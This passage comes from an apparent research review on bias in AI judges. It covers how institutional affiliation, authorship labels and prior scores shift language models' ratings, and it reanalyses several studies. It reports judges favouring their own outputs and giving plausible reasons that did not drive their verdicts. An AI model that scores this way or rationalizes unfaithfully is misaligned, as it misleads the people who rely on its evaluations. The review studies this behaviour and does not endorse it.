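Macharla Vasu and colleagues also claim that ordinary ratings conceal much of the bias. They distinguish the hard rating, which is the whole number the model gives the highest probability, from the soft rating, which is the average of all ten possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 6 when a paper is attributed to MIT, but 55% and 45% when the same paper is attributed to Gondar. The hard rating is 7 both times, but the soft rating falls from 6.60 to 6.55.

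For Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, higher-ranked institutions won 4.3% of comparisons on accepted papers by hard ratings and 68.6% by soft ones. Macharla Vasu and colleagues take this as a sign that alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers want, may have hidden the bias without removing it.

However, wins for lower-ranked institutions rose just as steeply, from 1.5% to 26.6%. Both sides win more often with the finer ratings because averages with two decimal places rarely tie, while whole numbers often do. A fairer measure is the share of untied comparisons that the higher-ranked institutions won. The table shows this share for accepted papers and the seven models with soft ratings.

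| Model | Hard ratings: higher-ranked wins / lower-ranked wins (%) | Soft ratings: higher-ranked wins / lower-ranked wins (%) | Higher-ranked share without ties, hard | Higher-ranked share without ties, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3 / 1.5 | 68.6 / 26.6 | 74% | 72% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 13.6 / 9.5 | 52.8 / 44.5 | 59% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 / 2.0 | 52.1 / 35.4 | 56% | 60% |
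| Mistral Small | 14.0 / 5.5 | 65.3 / 29.8 | 72% | 69% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 12.8 / 9.4 | 53.0 / 44.1 | 58% | 55% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7 / 9.8 | 49.8 / 29.6 | 70% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 / 1.1 | 56.8 / 27.7 | 61% | 67% |

For Ministral, the two shares are nearly the same. Five of the seven models show a slightly weaker preference in their soft ratings, and on rejected papers all seven do. Rounding alone could produce this pattern, so it isn't evidence that training masked a preference. Showing that would require comparing the same model before and after training.

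The soft ratings show that the preference extends to many papers whose printed scores are equal, but not how large it is, because a win by 0.01 of a point counts the same as a win by two points.

### Studies that found no effect

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, concluded, contrary to Howell and Macharla Vasu, that affiliation affected neither the scores nor the detection of errors. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 165 submissions to ICLR 2026 under a prestigious affiliation, an obscure one or none. The submissions were too recent for either model to have seen in training. The models wrote 9,900 reviews in all, some from the text and figures and others from the text alone, and 55 of the papers also appeared in versions with planted errors.

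Yet the average scores differ by about as much as those in the studies that found bias. Qwen gave 7.44 under prestigious affiliations and 7.38 under obscure ones, a gap of 0.8%, and Pixtral gave 7.13 and 7.08, a gap of 0.7%. Howell and colleagues found gaps of 1.0% for their editor and 0.6% for their reviewer, and treated them as a robust bias. Alharbi supports the finding on error detection with significance tests but gives only averages for the scores. The two studies disagree mainly about whether an effect of this size counts as bias.

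Alharbi's obscure institutions were also fictitious. A model can't have learned anything bad about a university that doesn't exist, so the test may have understated the penalty for real obscure universities.

The same experiment suggests that the models were poor at judging papers from their text. Human reviewers had given an average of 3.4 to papers that ICLR clearly rejected and 6.8 to those it clearly accepted. When the two models saw only the text, their average scores for every group of papers were between 7.0 and 7.2. Because that range is so narrow, even a gap of 0.05 between affiliations may not be trivial.

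Names had little effect on the models' reviews, but the models also missed most of the 145 planted errors, such as a speed-up given as 2.5-fold in the abstract and 2.25-fold in the results. They caught 12.1% of the errors when simply asked for a review and 22.2% when asked to cross-check the paper's claims. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures that the model had never received.

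Other studies also suggest that language models struggle to judge a paper's quality. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that reviews written entirely by a language model gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT assessed retracted articles without mentioning the retractions or the problems that had led to them.

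*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (2026) also reports no significant affiliation bias in any of five open models. The models read 200 papers on organ transplants and guessed which quarter of the journal rankings each had appeared in. They saw the papers with no affiliation, with the US National Institutes of Health, and with the Walter Reed Army Institute, which came last in the ranking the researchers used. Here too the models could barely do the task, naming the right quarter for 25% to 35% of papers when random guessing would have got 25%.

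The detailed counts still show a slight preference for the National Institutes of Health over Walter Reed. All five models placed more papers in the top half of the rankings under the NIH affiliation. The differences ranged from 2 to 10 papers out of 200, and the combined totals were 536 and 515 out of 1,000. Any one of these differences could easily be due to chance. The combined gap of 2 percentage points is close to the one in an earlier study of GPT-3.5 by von Wedel and colleagues, which the transplantation paper describes. In that study, higher-ranked affiliations raised the acceptance rate of abstracts by 1.7 points, compared with 12.5 points in earlier research on human reviewers.

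Most of these experiments are consistent with a small preference for prestigious institutions, often around 1% of the score, but only some collected enough ratings to detect it. All of the models tested date from early 2025 or before. Popov's test of late-2026 models found name effects of a similar size, although it used short texts and file names instead of scientific papers and universities.

A preference of 1% is also far smaller than the effect of Smith's name on human reviewers, but the comparison is unfair. Harvard is a weaker cue than a Nobel prize, and the PNAS papers were good enough that the model rarely rejected them under any name. Howell and colleagues expect a larger penalty for papers nearer the borderline. They recommend giving the same papers to human and AI reviewers to test whether a model adds to the bias of human review or reduces it.

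### Whether prestige is a reasonable shortcut

The size of a preference doesn't determine whether it is justified. Anjana Ahuja raised the case for prestige in a Financial Times column about *Nobel and novice*, which the blog Equality by Lot (2022) reposted. Prizes are one benchmark of quality, so status might serve as "a reasonable short-cut in decision-making". Gemini's stated concern about resources in Lagos is a cruder version of the same idea. Machine-learning experiments can require expensive computers, so a reviewer might doubt that a poorly funded group ran all the experiments it describes.

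Howell and colleagues accept that affiliation can be informative in real life, but argue that because they kept the text identical in their experiment, "prestige carries no incremental information about the work being evaluated". If an affiliation still lowers the score, it is acting as a marker of status, and they call the result bias.

Their argument relies on the fact that each run gave the model one paper with one affiliation, and no indication that thousands of other runs contained the same paper under other names. Even an ideal judge with accurate beliefs about universities would show a label effect in this experiment, unless it could assess quality from the text without error.

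The editor's penalty, about 0.8 of a point, is also small enough that modest beliefs could explain it. If the shrinkage formula's weight on the judge's own reading (w) is 0.5, the penalty would follow from a belief that submissions from Harvard and Stanford are on average 1.7 points better out of 100. If w is 0.8, the believed difference would have to be about 4 points. Neither belief is absurd, given that the editor's scores had a standard deviation of 10.

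Howell and colleagues also answer a related defence, that an editor with limited space might decline a weak-seeming paper from a famous laboratory because a better one will soon arrive. They reply that the model assessed each paper in isolation, with no queue and no limit on acceptances. This rebuts the defence, and a queue would in any case favour obscure authors. But because the model assessed each paper in isolation, it also could not detect that the texts were the same.

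The argument is stronger as a point about fairness. An author at a little-known university who writes the same paper as someone at Harvard gets a lower score, and can object that they deserved the same one even if the judge's beliefs are accurate.

There are better reasons to doubt that the models used prestige sensibly. These include the false belief about tenure in the invented CVs, if it also affects the reviewing model, and the pattern across fields. Howell and colleagues suggest that affiliation should matter most in biology, where the work depends on well-equipped laboratories, and less in the social sciences, where readers can more easily check the claims. But the editor's penalty, their most reliable result, was largest in the social sciences at 1.7%, followed by biology at 1.1% and the physical sciences at 0.5%. The larger penalty in the social sciences could still be rational if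 the model judges social science papers poorly, but nobody has shown that it does.

Prestige also influenced the models' judgments of things a reader can check. QwQ's output suggested that one paper with theoretical results was "more likely to be rigorous" because its author was at MIT, although a reviewer can check a mathematical argument directly. Howell and colleagues asked for a single score covering novelty, rigour, correctness, clarity and contribution. An affiliation may be some evidence that an experiment went as described, but hardly that a paragraph is clear. Separate scores would show whether the penalty for an obscure affiliation applies only to qualities the text leaves in doubt.

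A judge that uses reputation consistently should give an anonymous paper a score between those it gives the same paper when it comes from a famous source and from an obscure one, since the unknown author could be either. Human reviewers did this in *Nobel and novice*, and both of Alharbi's models did too, though by tiny margins. In the study by Howell and colleagues, the anonymous papers scored lowest. Popov found that files with a personal name tended to score higher than neutral ones. If this pattern is more than chance, part of the label effect comes from judges favoring work with any name attached, which beliefs about good and bad universities do not easily explain.

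Some judges may use reputation too little. Alharbi's models could hardly distinguish the papers that ICLR accepted from those it rejected, so under the formula they should have relied heavily on the author's affiliation, but they barely used it. That made them fairer to obscure authors, but their scores were of little use for choosing papers. A publication record would probably have improved their accuracy because, unlike an affiliation, it reflects the author's own work. An editor can look up that record without an AI judge, which avoids counting it twice.

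None of these experiments can show how well an affiliation predicts a paper's quality, because they assigned affiliations at random. Measuring that requires real submissions with their real authors. A journal could collect blind scores from an AI judge and later compare them with an independent measure of each paper's quality. If papers from prestigious institutions turned out better than others with the same blind score, the affiliation would contain information that the judge had missed, and the size of the difference would show how much weight it deserves. Successful replication would be a better measure of quality than citations, which an author's fame can increase.

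## Labels saying that a person, a rival model or the judge itself wrote the text

A judge that compares chatbot answers or scores essays may see a cue about whether a person or a model wrote the text, and sometimes about whether the judge itself did. Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own outputs, and it can have two causes. A judge may favour its own writing style even when nothing identifies the source, or it may give a higher score to any text whose label names the judge as the author. Only the second is a label effect, so removing the label would not correct a preference for style.

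### Self-preference without a label

The simplest test of self-preference is to show a judge its own answer beside another model's and count how often it picks its own. A high count is weak evidence of bias, because a strong model often does write the better answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known correct answers to separate the two. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified, because those answers were better. But judges also chose their own wrong answers over correct ones, particularly on problems they were bad at solving.

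Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even a judge's preference for its own inferior answers may not be self-preference. A judge that cannot solve a problem is probably also unsure which of two solutions is right, and may pick the wrong one whoever wrote it. They took problems on which the judge had given an inferior answer, replaced that answer with an equally inferior one from a different model, and measured how much the judge's preference fell. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5% of being the better one. It gave other models' wrong answers almost the same probability, which left only 0.3 points of self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average of 62.0%, which was 19.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.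 Over 37,448 comparisons, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, but the share varied widely between models, as it did between these two.

Popov found that two of three current models favoured their own family's texts even when no label named the writer. In his second study, the judges scored 90 texts written by models from the same three companies. He predicted each judge's score for its own family's texts from how harshly it scored in general and how well those texts did with the other judges. Under a neutral file name, Gemini 4 Argon scored its own family's texts 0.55 points above the prediction on the ten-point scale and GPT-6.1 Sol 0.34 above, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own 0.28 below. A judge can favour its own text without recognising it, since the training that shaped how a model writes may also have shaped what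 it counts as good writing.

### The word "own" on work that has no style

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae and colleagues studied the label separately from prose style by having models choose story constraints instead of writing stories. They gave ten models the same list of 200 one-sentence constraints, covering events, characters, settings and style, and asked each model 30 times to choose the 20 it found most useful. The same ten models then judged the 300 sets for originality, coherence and two other qualities on a seven-point scale. No set contained its chooser's own phrasing, but the choices still differed by model, and a simple classifier correctly identified which of the ten models had chosen the set in 50.7% of cases.

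In the blind condition, seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for each judge's severity and the general quality of each model's choices, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave at least 81% of their ratings on each quality as one of two neighbouring scores. They also found no significant average self-preference when they analysed all ten judges and let the preference vary from judge to judge. However, they found large differences between judges, so a particular judge may still have favoured its own sets.

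The preference returned when the sets were labelled. Chae and colleagues paired each judge's own sets with another model's sets that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. They then described each set to the judge as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Sets scored 0.43 points higher with the first description than with the second, whichever model had chosen them. All ten judges favored sets labelled as their own, though their scores shifted differently. Compared with its scores without labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised sets labelled as its own by 0.30 and lowered the others by 0.34. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised sets labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered the others.

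They avoided real model names because names have reputations. In an earlier experiment, *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged one another's texts under true and false names. Claude favoured its own texts more strongly when it could see the names. This may not be self-preference alone, because the other two judges also favoured texts with Claude's name on them. Preference for Claude's texts fell from 60% to about 18% when they carried Gemini's name.

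The label "your own selection" is fair evidence of quality only for a judge that really chooses better sets than other models, and ten models cannot all be better than the average of the other nine. If the judges' expectations were accurate and they gave them similar weight, some would favour their own sets and others their rivals', and the average effect would be close to zero. An average preference for their own sets could be justified only if the judges took "another language model" to mean models in general, many of which are weaker than these ten.

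The effect also depends on what the judge is asked to assess. Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, which a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12, which simple self-preference would not explain.

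Popov's file names had less effect. When a text came from the judge's own family, Gemini scored it 0.16 points higher and GPT 0.02 points higher if the file name credited that family rather than a rival. Claude showed no significant difference. The text's actual author affected all three judges' scores more than the file name did. A file name is a weaker cue than a direct statement in the prompt, and GPT-6.1 Sol may not treat "ChatGPT" as a name for itself.

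### Human labels and AI labels

Most judges also prefer text labeled as human-written. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) measured this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of the styles from Barbara Wright's English translation and had AI models write their own versions. Judges saw the two versions side by side and chose the one that better fitted the style. Some comparisons had no labels, some had correct labels and others had swapped labels.

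In the first study, people and 13 models compared Queneau's versions with GPT-4's. In the second, 14 models judged versions written by all 14. The table shows how often the judges chose the AI-written text.

| Judges | Writer of the AI versions | Blind | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus correct, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | GPT-4 | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 |
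| 13 models | GPT-4 | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |
| 14 models | The same 14 models | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 |

People also preferred text with a human label, but the models' effect was 2.5 times as large, and each of the 13 models showed a larger effect than the people did on average. The human label in this test also named Queneau, so the judges might have been deferring to a famous author. Haverals and Martin repeated the model test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". The effects were similar in size both times.

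These differences look far larger than the fractions of a point in other studies, partly because of the method. Swapping the labels changes both texts' labels at once, so the figures combine any penalty for the AI label with any bonus for the human one. The judge must also pick one of the texts, so even a slight preference can decide every close comparison.

In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 40 people and eight models to rate how much they trusted answers to health questions. Health professionals wrote some of the answers and GPT-4o wrote the rest. The answers were labelled human or AI, sometimes falsely. People gave an average of 3.80 out of 5 to answers labelled human and 3.67 to answers labelled AI. All eight models also rated answers higher when they were labelled human, and the difference was statistically significant for most of them.

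Sun and colleagues looked for an explanation inside several open models. They measured attention, the weight that a model's calculations give to each part of the input. When a model produced its rating, it gave more attention per word to the label than to the answer, especially when the label said a human wrote the answer. They acknowledge that this pattern accompanies the label effect but does not show what caused it.

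Both studies contain good evidence that the preference for human labels does not come from an accurate prior about quality. Sun's judges, both people and models, rated GPT-4o's answers higher than the professionals' answers. In the larger study by Haverals and Martin, blind judges chose the AI version slightly more than half the time. By the judges' own standards, an AI label should therefore have been neutral or slightly favourable. A patient may still have a good reason to trust a professional's answer more, since the professional is accountable for it and may have checked it, but that reason does not apply to judging which passage sounds more like Cockney.

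Both teams suspect that the models learned the preference from people. Developers train models on human judgments, so models may learn a shortcut that people take when they see an AI label. Neither study tested this by comparing models before and after such training.

### Why a judge's reasons are a weak audit

Many AI judges write a short justification with each verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading these justifications can reveal bias. The researchers gave six older models 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories to judge. They added a sentence about its source after each text, such as that a human author had written it. They then swapped the two sentences in each pair and measured how much the judges' choices changed.

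The judges preferred human sources to language models, and language models to "an unknown source". On the question-answering pairs, GPT-4o also ranked "a human expert in the field" above all of these. The preference for humans over models is better supported than the rest of this order. Only GPT-4o was tested with the expert label, and the detailed results for models against unknown sources cover only two judges, with differences of 2 to 4 points. The preference for humans over models was larger, especially on stories, where it was 16 points for GPT-4o and 45 for Gemma 3 27B.

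The judges' written reasons mentioned the source in at most 2% of cases. A low rate does not always mean that a judge left out its real reason, because a label that changes six verdicts in a hundred would need to be mentioned in only about six justifications. Gemma's results on stories are harder to explain this way, because the labels moved its choices by 45 points and it mentioned them in 1.5% of its reasons.

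Mentioning a label doesn't prove that it influenced the judge, either. Qwen3-235B referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on the question-answering pairs, but swapping the ethnic labels moved its choices by only 3 points. An auditor relying on these reasons would have missed several real biases and suspected one that was almost absent.

Haverals and Martin show how a judge can give sensible reasons for opposite verdicts. Wright's Cockney passage imitates the accent in its spelling, while GPT-4's uses mostly standard spelling with slang such as "geezer". The 13 models chose GPT-4's version 9 times out of 39 when the labels were correct and 35 times out of 39 when they were swapped. Mistral Medium 3 criticized GPT-4's version as "standard English with occasional slang" when it was labelled as AI, and praised it as "more natural and less forced" when it was labelled as human.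 Both descriptions are fair, because Wright's spelling makes her version richer but also harder to read. A judge can therefore find a true reason for whichever passage it has chosen, and a reader needs both justifications to see the fault.

In 32.5% of 5,846 such pairs in the second study, the judge picked a different text after the labels were swapped. Combined with the average shift of 25.8 points, this implies that about 29 verdicts in 100 moved toward the human label and about 3 moved away from it. In 96% of the pairs where the verdict changed, at least one criterion that had supported one text now supported the other. Arguments about vocabulary or keeping to a formal rule switched sides in about 30% of pairs, and arguments about clarity in 9%.

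*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) uses the term "rationalization bias" for a judge's tendency to give plausible reasons that cite features which did not cause its decision. Instead of relying on those reasons, it proposes testing for cue invariance. An auditor keeps the texts fixed, changes the cue, such as an authorship label, and checks whether the verdict and explanation stay the same. This takes more model calls than reading one justification, but it measures the cue's influence directly.

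### Small averages and large effects on single texts

Most of the judges in these experiments are at least a generation old. Popov's study tested three models in use in late 2026, changing only the file name. On his own four texts, a file name crediting an AI model lowered the average score from GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.09 and from Gemini 4 Argon by 0.20, but raised the average from Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 0.12, relative to the neutral name and Sergey combined. Claude gave its highest scores to texts credited to rival models, 0.28 above the neutral name alone. On the 90 AI-written texts, all three judges gave higher scores under human names than under model names, by 0.11 to 0.13. The preference for people therefore persists in current models, at about 1% of the scale.

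Scores for individual texts changed much more. The largest gap between two file names on the same text was 0.39 points for GPT, 0.68 for Gemini and 0.85 for Claude, in each case on an extract from a popular book. Claude's average scores for the best and worst of the four texts were 1.9 points apart, so changing the file name could change the extract's score by almost half that much.

Popov separates a persistent bias, which a label adds to every text, from a document-specific bias, which changes with the text. For Claude, the persistent bias had a standard deviation of 0.11 points and the document-specific bias 0.22. Claude scored texts 0.10 points lower on average under its own name than under its rivals' names, but the effect depended on the text. Its own name raised the exam answer's score by 0.75 and lowered the book extract's by 0.56 and the chess survey's by 0.49.

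Gemini's scores for files named after Chen and Sergey show how such cancelling affects the person judged. Suppose each text's pass mark is the average score Gemini gives it under Sergey's name, and Gemini rates each file once. Sergey then passes about half the time. Gemini's single ratings vary around their average with a standard deviation of about 0.26 points. If they follow a bell curve with the same spread for every text, Chen's chances of passing are as follows.

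| Text | Gemini's average for Chen minus Sergey | Chen's chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Exam answer | +0.24 | 82% |
| Chess survey | +0.01 | 52% |
| Teaching assignment | −0.11 | 34% |
| Book extract | −0.35 | 9% |
| Average of the four | −0.05 | 44% |

An auditor who looked only at the average difference would find a gap of 0.05 points and probably ignore it. But the person who wrote the book extract would have a 9% chance of passing instead of 50% because of a file name. The bonus on exam answers doesn't help that person, since it goes to someone else or to a different piece of work. People deserve to be judged on the text they submitted, and on this text the judge was wrong by 0.35.

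A fixed adjustment would not help. Adding 0.05 to every file with Chen's name would bring the average gap to zero, but the book extract would still be 0.30 behind and the exam answer would be 0.29 ahead. Popov suggests that scrambling file names and other metadata would reduce the effect.

### Tasks with checkable answers

A label should matter less when the judge can check whether an answer is right. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, compared how language models rate a proposed answer with what they do about it. They presented the same answer as the model's own, as another model's or without an author. On a seven-point scale of reliability, 40 model versions scored the answer an average of 0.105 points higher when the label credited it to them than when it credited a different model. That is about a quarter of the effect Chae and colleagues found on story constraints.

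In a separate task, the models received wrong answers and could correct them. All 34 versions in the comparison corrected every one, in 1,073 replies where the label named the model itself and 1,036 where it named another model. Models that gave higher ratings to their own work were no more likely to leave errors in it.

However, no model made a mistake under either label in this test, so the questions were too easy to show whether a label can make correction worse. Satla and Nagaraj also used 60 public reasoning questions that left more room for error. When 18 of the versions were given a wrong answer to these questions, they reached the right one 0.11 percentage points more often if the label named them as the wrong answer's author (95% interval −1.25 to 1.45). Two other groups of models showed no clear difference either. The 18 versions still rated wrong answers about 0.10 points higher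 when the label named them as the author.

Satla and Nagaraj leave two explanations open. The label may change only the number a model reports without affecting how it decides, or it may also affect the decision, but too weakly to outweigh clear evidence that an answer is wrong. They propose testing the same labels on questions of increasing difficulty. If the second explanation is right, the label should begin to affect corrections as the evidence becomes less clear. Even if the first is right, the ratings could do harm where a developer uses them to rank two close answers or to accept everything above a threshold.

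Experiments on logical errors also suggest that checkable tasks protect models, but not people, from label effects. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy such as a hasty generalisation. Each person saw one kind of label throughout, or none. On a five-point scale, people rated the fallacious comments 3.35 when they were labelled human, 2.53 when they were labelled AI and 2.40 when they had no label. The label made little difference to ratings of sound comments. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments, and their scores did not differ significantly between any two labels.

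Haverals and Martin found the opposite, that models reacted to labels more strongly than people did. The results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also among the judges that put more trust in health answers with a human label. A judge can find a fallacy by reading the comment, but it cannot tell from an answer alone how far to trust medical advice.

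Labels can sway AI judges even when a task has an exact rule, if the judges don't check it. One of Queneau's exercises is a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, in this case "e". Wright's version never uses the letter, and GPT-4's uses it nine times. The 13 models still chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 comparisons with correct labels, and in 23 of 36 when the labels were swapped so that it appeared to be the human's. GPT-4o Mini praised it for "effectively omitting the letter 'e' throughout the narrative". People chose GPT-4's version less often when the labels were swapped, in 6 of 33 comparisons instead of 12 of 31. All of these samples are small.

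## An earlier score shown to the judge

A judge may learn what someone else thought of a work before reading it. This happens to human reviewers when a conference asks authors to disclose past rejections. In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) had 133 junior machine-learning researchers each review one of 19 papers. Those told that a similar venue had rejected the paper scored it 0.78 points lower on a 10-point scale (95% interval 0.24 to 1.30).

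An AI judge can be shown an earlier verdict in several ways. In a revision loop, drafts that score below the pass mark go back to the writer, and the old score may still be in the prompt when the judge gets the new draft. In a pipeline, a cheap classifier may label an item and pass the label to a stronger judge. When a teacher marks a whole class in one chat, every earlier report and grade stays in the model's context.

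The worry in each case is anchoring, in which a value seen beforehand influences a later judgment even when the value is uninformative. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. Their estimates were 25% after the 10 and 45% after the 65. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) report in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* that irrelevant numbers in a prompt also shift language models' judgments. The effect of an earlier score is harder to assess than the effect of the wheel, because the score is supposed to be about the work.

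### Twenty texts with three histories

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) kept the text fixed and changed only what the judge was told about its earlier score. They set 20 tasks, five each in summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions, and had GPT-5.2 write one "competent but not exceptional" answer to each. Judges scored the answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

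In the blind condition, the judge saw only the task, the answer and the marking criteria. The second condition added that the submission was a revision, and the third also added an attempt number and a prior score. The prior score was a random number between 0 and 3.99, always below the pass mark because an accepted draft would not come back for another round. Each of eight models scored every answer 100 times in each condition at each of four temperatures. Of the 192,000 scoring attempts, 185,271 produced a usable score.

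The table compares the third condition with the blind one.

| Judge | Change in average score (out of 5) | Change in acceptance rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

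The fall in scores was statistically significant for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, whose rise in acceptance could also be chance. The effect on Claude varied a great deal between tasks, with a 95% interval from −1.14 to −0.25. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Among the Llama models, the smallest reacted the most, but the largest reacted slightly more than the middle one. A small change in score can also come with a sizeable change in decisions. Gemma's average score fell by only 0.07, but its acceptance rate fell by nearly 6 points.

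Scores near the top of a scale have more room to fall than to rise, which could exaggerate the effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 60 combinations of judge and task with a blind average between 3 and 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23.

Code review was almost unaffected, with an average fall of 0.05, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other kinds of task. Being able to check the work does not seem to explain the difference, because factual questions can also be checked and they showed the largest fall.

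### Whether the number mattered

A judge that treated the earlier score as evidence would respond to how high or low that score was. Suppose the judge would score a text 5 on its own and gives the earlier score a weight of one fifth. An earlier score of 1.0 should then lower its verdict to 4.2, and one of 3.9 should lower it only to about 4.8.

GPT-4.1 did not seem to do this on a creative-writing task that Kapetanovic and colleagues examined closely. Its average score was 5.00 in the blind condition, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 with the full metadata. Without metadata, the model gave a 93% probability to "5" as the first digit of its score. With metadata, it gave almost 100% to "4", whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. The presence of the metadata mattered far more than the number in it, a pattern the researchers call threshold-like. In the same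 test, the smallest Llama model showed a weaker version of the pattern, and the two larger ones' results hardly changed.

The first digit is a coarse measure, however. Scores of 4.0 and 4.9 both begin with a 4, so the earlier score could have changed the decimals without affecting these probabilities. On a summarising task, where the analysis used the whole score, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's verdict by 0.27 points. A straight line fitted to the results gives a verdict of about 3.4 after an earlier score of 1.0 and 4.2 after one of 3.9, compared with a blind average of 4.25. The shrinkage formula gives almost the same values if the earlier score has a weight of 27%. The threshold-like pattern may therefore be specific to one text rather than GPT-4.1's general behaviour.

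The design also can't show which part of the metadata lowered the scores. The third condition differs from the second in layout, attempt number and prior score, and "Attempt: 3" might by itself suggest that the text keeps failing. Because the prior scores were random, the experiment can show whether a higher prior score leads to a higher verdict, but not how showing any score at all affects the verdict. Kapetanovic and colleagues suggest adding a condition with the same layout and an irrelevant number.

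### Wrong labels in a compliance system

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 real cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns. People had labelled each case as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had got 219 right and 222 wrong.

GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the classifier's 222 errors in the blind condition, 23.0% when told only that the case was a revision, and 11.3% when shown the classifier's wrong label as the earlier verdict. For the other 219 cases, the researchers planted a random wrong label, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 cases it had judged correctly without the label, it switched to the planted label in 17 (10.2%).

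The content of the earlier verdict clearly mattered here. GPT-4.1 gave the planted label in 25 of the 219 cases before seeing it and in 41 afterwards. A general loss of confidence in the case would not have shifted its answers so strongly towards that particular wrong label.

### When the earlier verdict is real evidence

Both experiments deliberately gave the judges random earlier scores, but the judges had no way of knowing that. A real earlier score usually comes from someone who has read the work, so a judge that ignores it may be discarding evidence. Lowering a verdict in response to the scores was therefore not necessarily a mistake.

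In the compliance data, GPT-4.1 was right in 215 of the 441 cases in the blind condition, and the old classifier was right in 219. Each could have caught some of the other's errors, but GPT-4.1 never saw a correct label. It made 23 fewer corrections when it saw the classifier's wrong labels. In the blind condition, it had also misjudged 52 of the cases that the classifier got right. If seeing the correct labels had fixed 23 of those errors, showing GPT-4.1 the classifier's real output would not have reduced its overall accuracy.

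Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, measured both the harm and the help of showing a judge an opposing verdict. Their AI judges could run code, query databases and inspect files to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task. Separate automatic checks supplied the right answer. After recording each judge's verdict, the researchers ran the judge again with a note saying that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

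| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | How often a reviewer must be right to do no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 | 150 of 232 | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 | 120 of 289 | 62% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 | 126 of 273 | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 | 81 of 247 | 49% |

All four judges deferred to the note more readily when it was right, so their own checks had some influence. To estimate the effect of real notes, suppose a reviewer is right with probability p, whether or not the judge is, and that a note agreeing with the judge changes nothing. Opus would then lose 287 × (1 − p) correct verdicts and gain 150 × p. The two are equal when p is about 0.66. A reviewer as accurate as Opus would add about 46 correct verdicts in 979, while one who was right 60% of the time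 would remove about 25. A judge with information about the reviewer's reliability could avoid this loss by ignoring a poor reviewer.

Some of the verdicts are hard to defend even if the reviewer is usually right. In one case, a judge queried a database and confirmed that all 200 customer records had moved correctly, then failed the agent, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." The direct check left almost no room for error, so the expert's opinion should have counted for almost nothing. Brown and colleagues classify most of the two Claude judges' harmful changes as cases where the judge reached the right conclusion and then overrode it.

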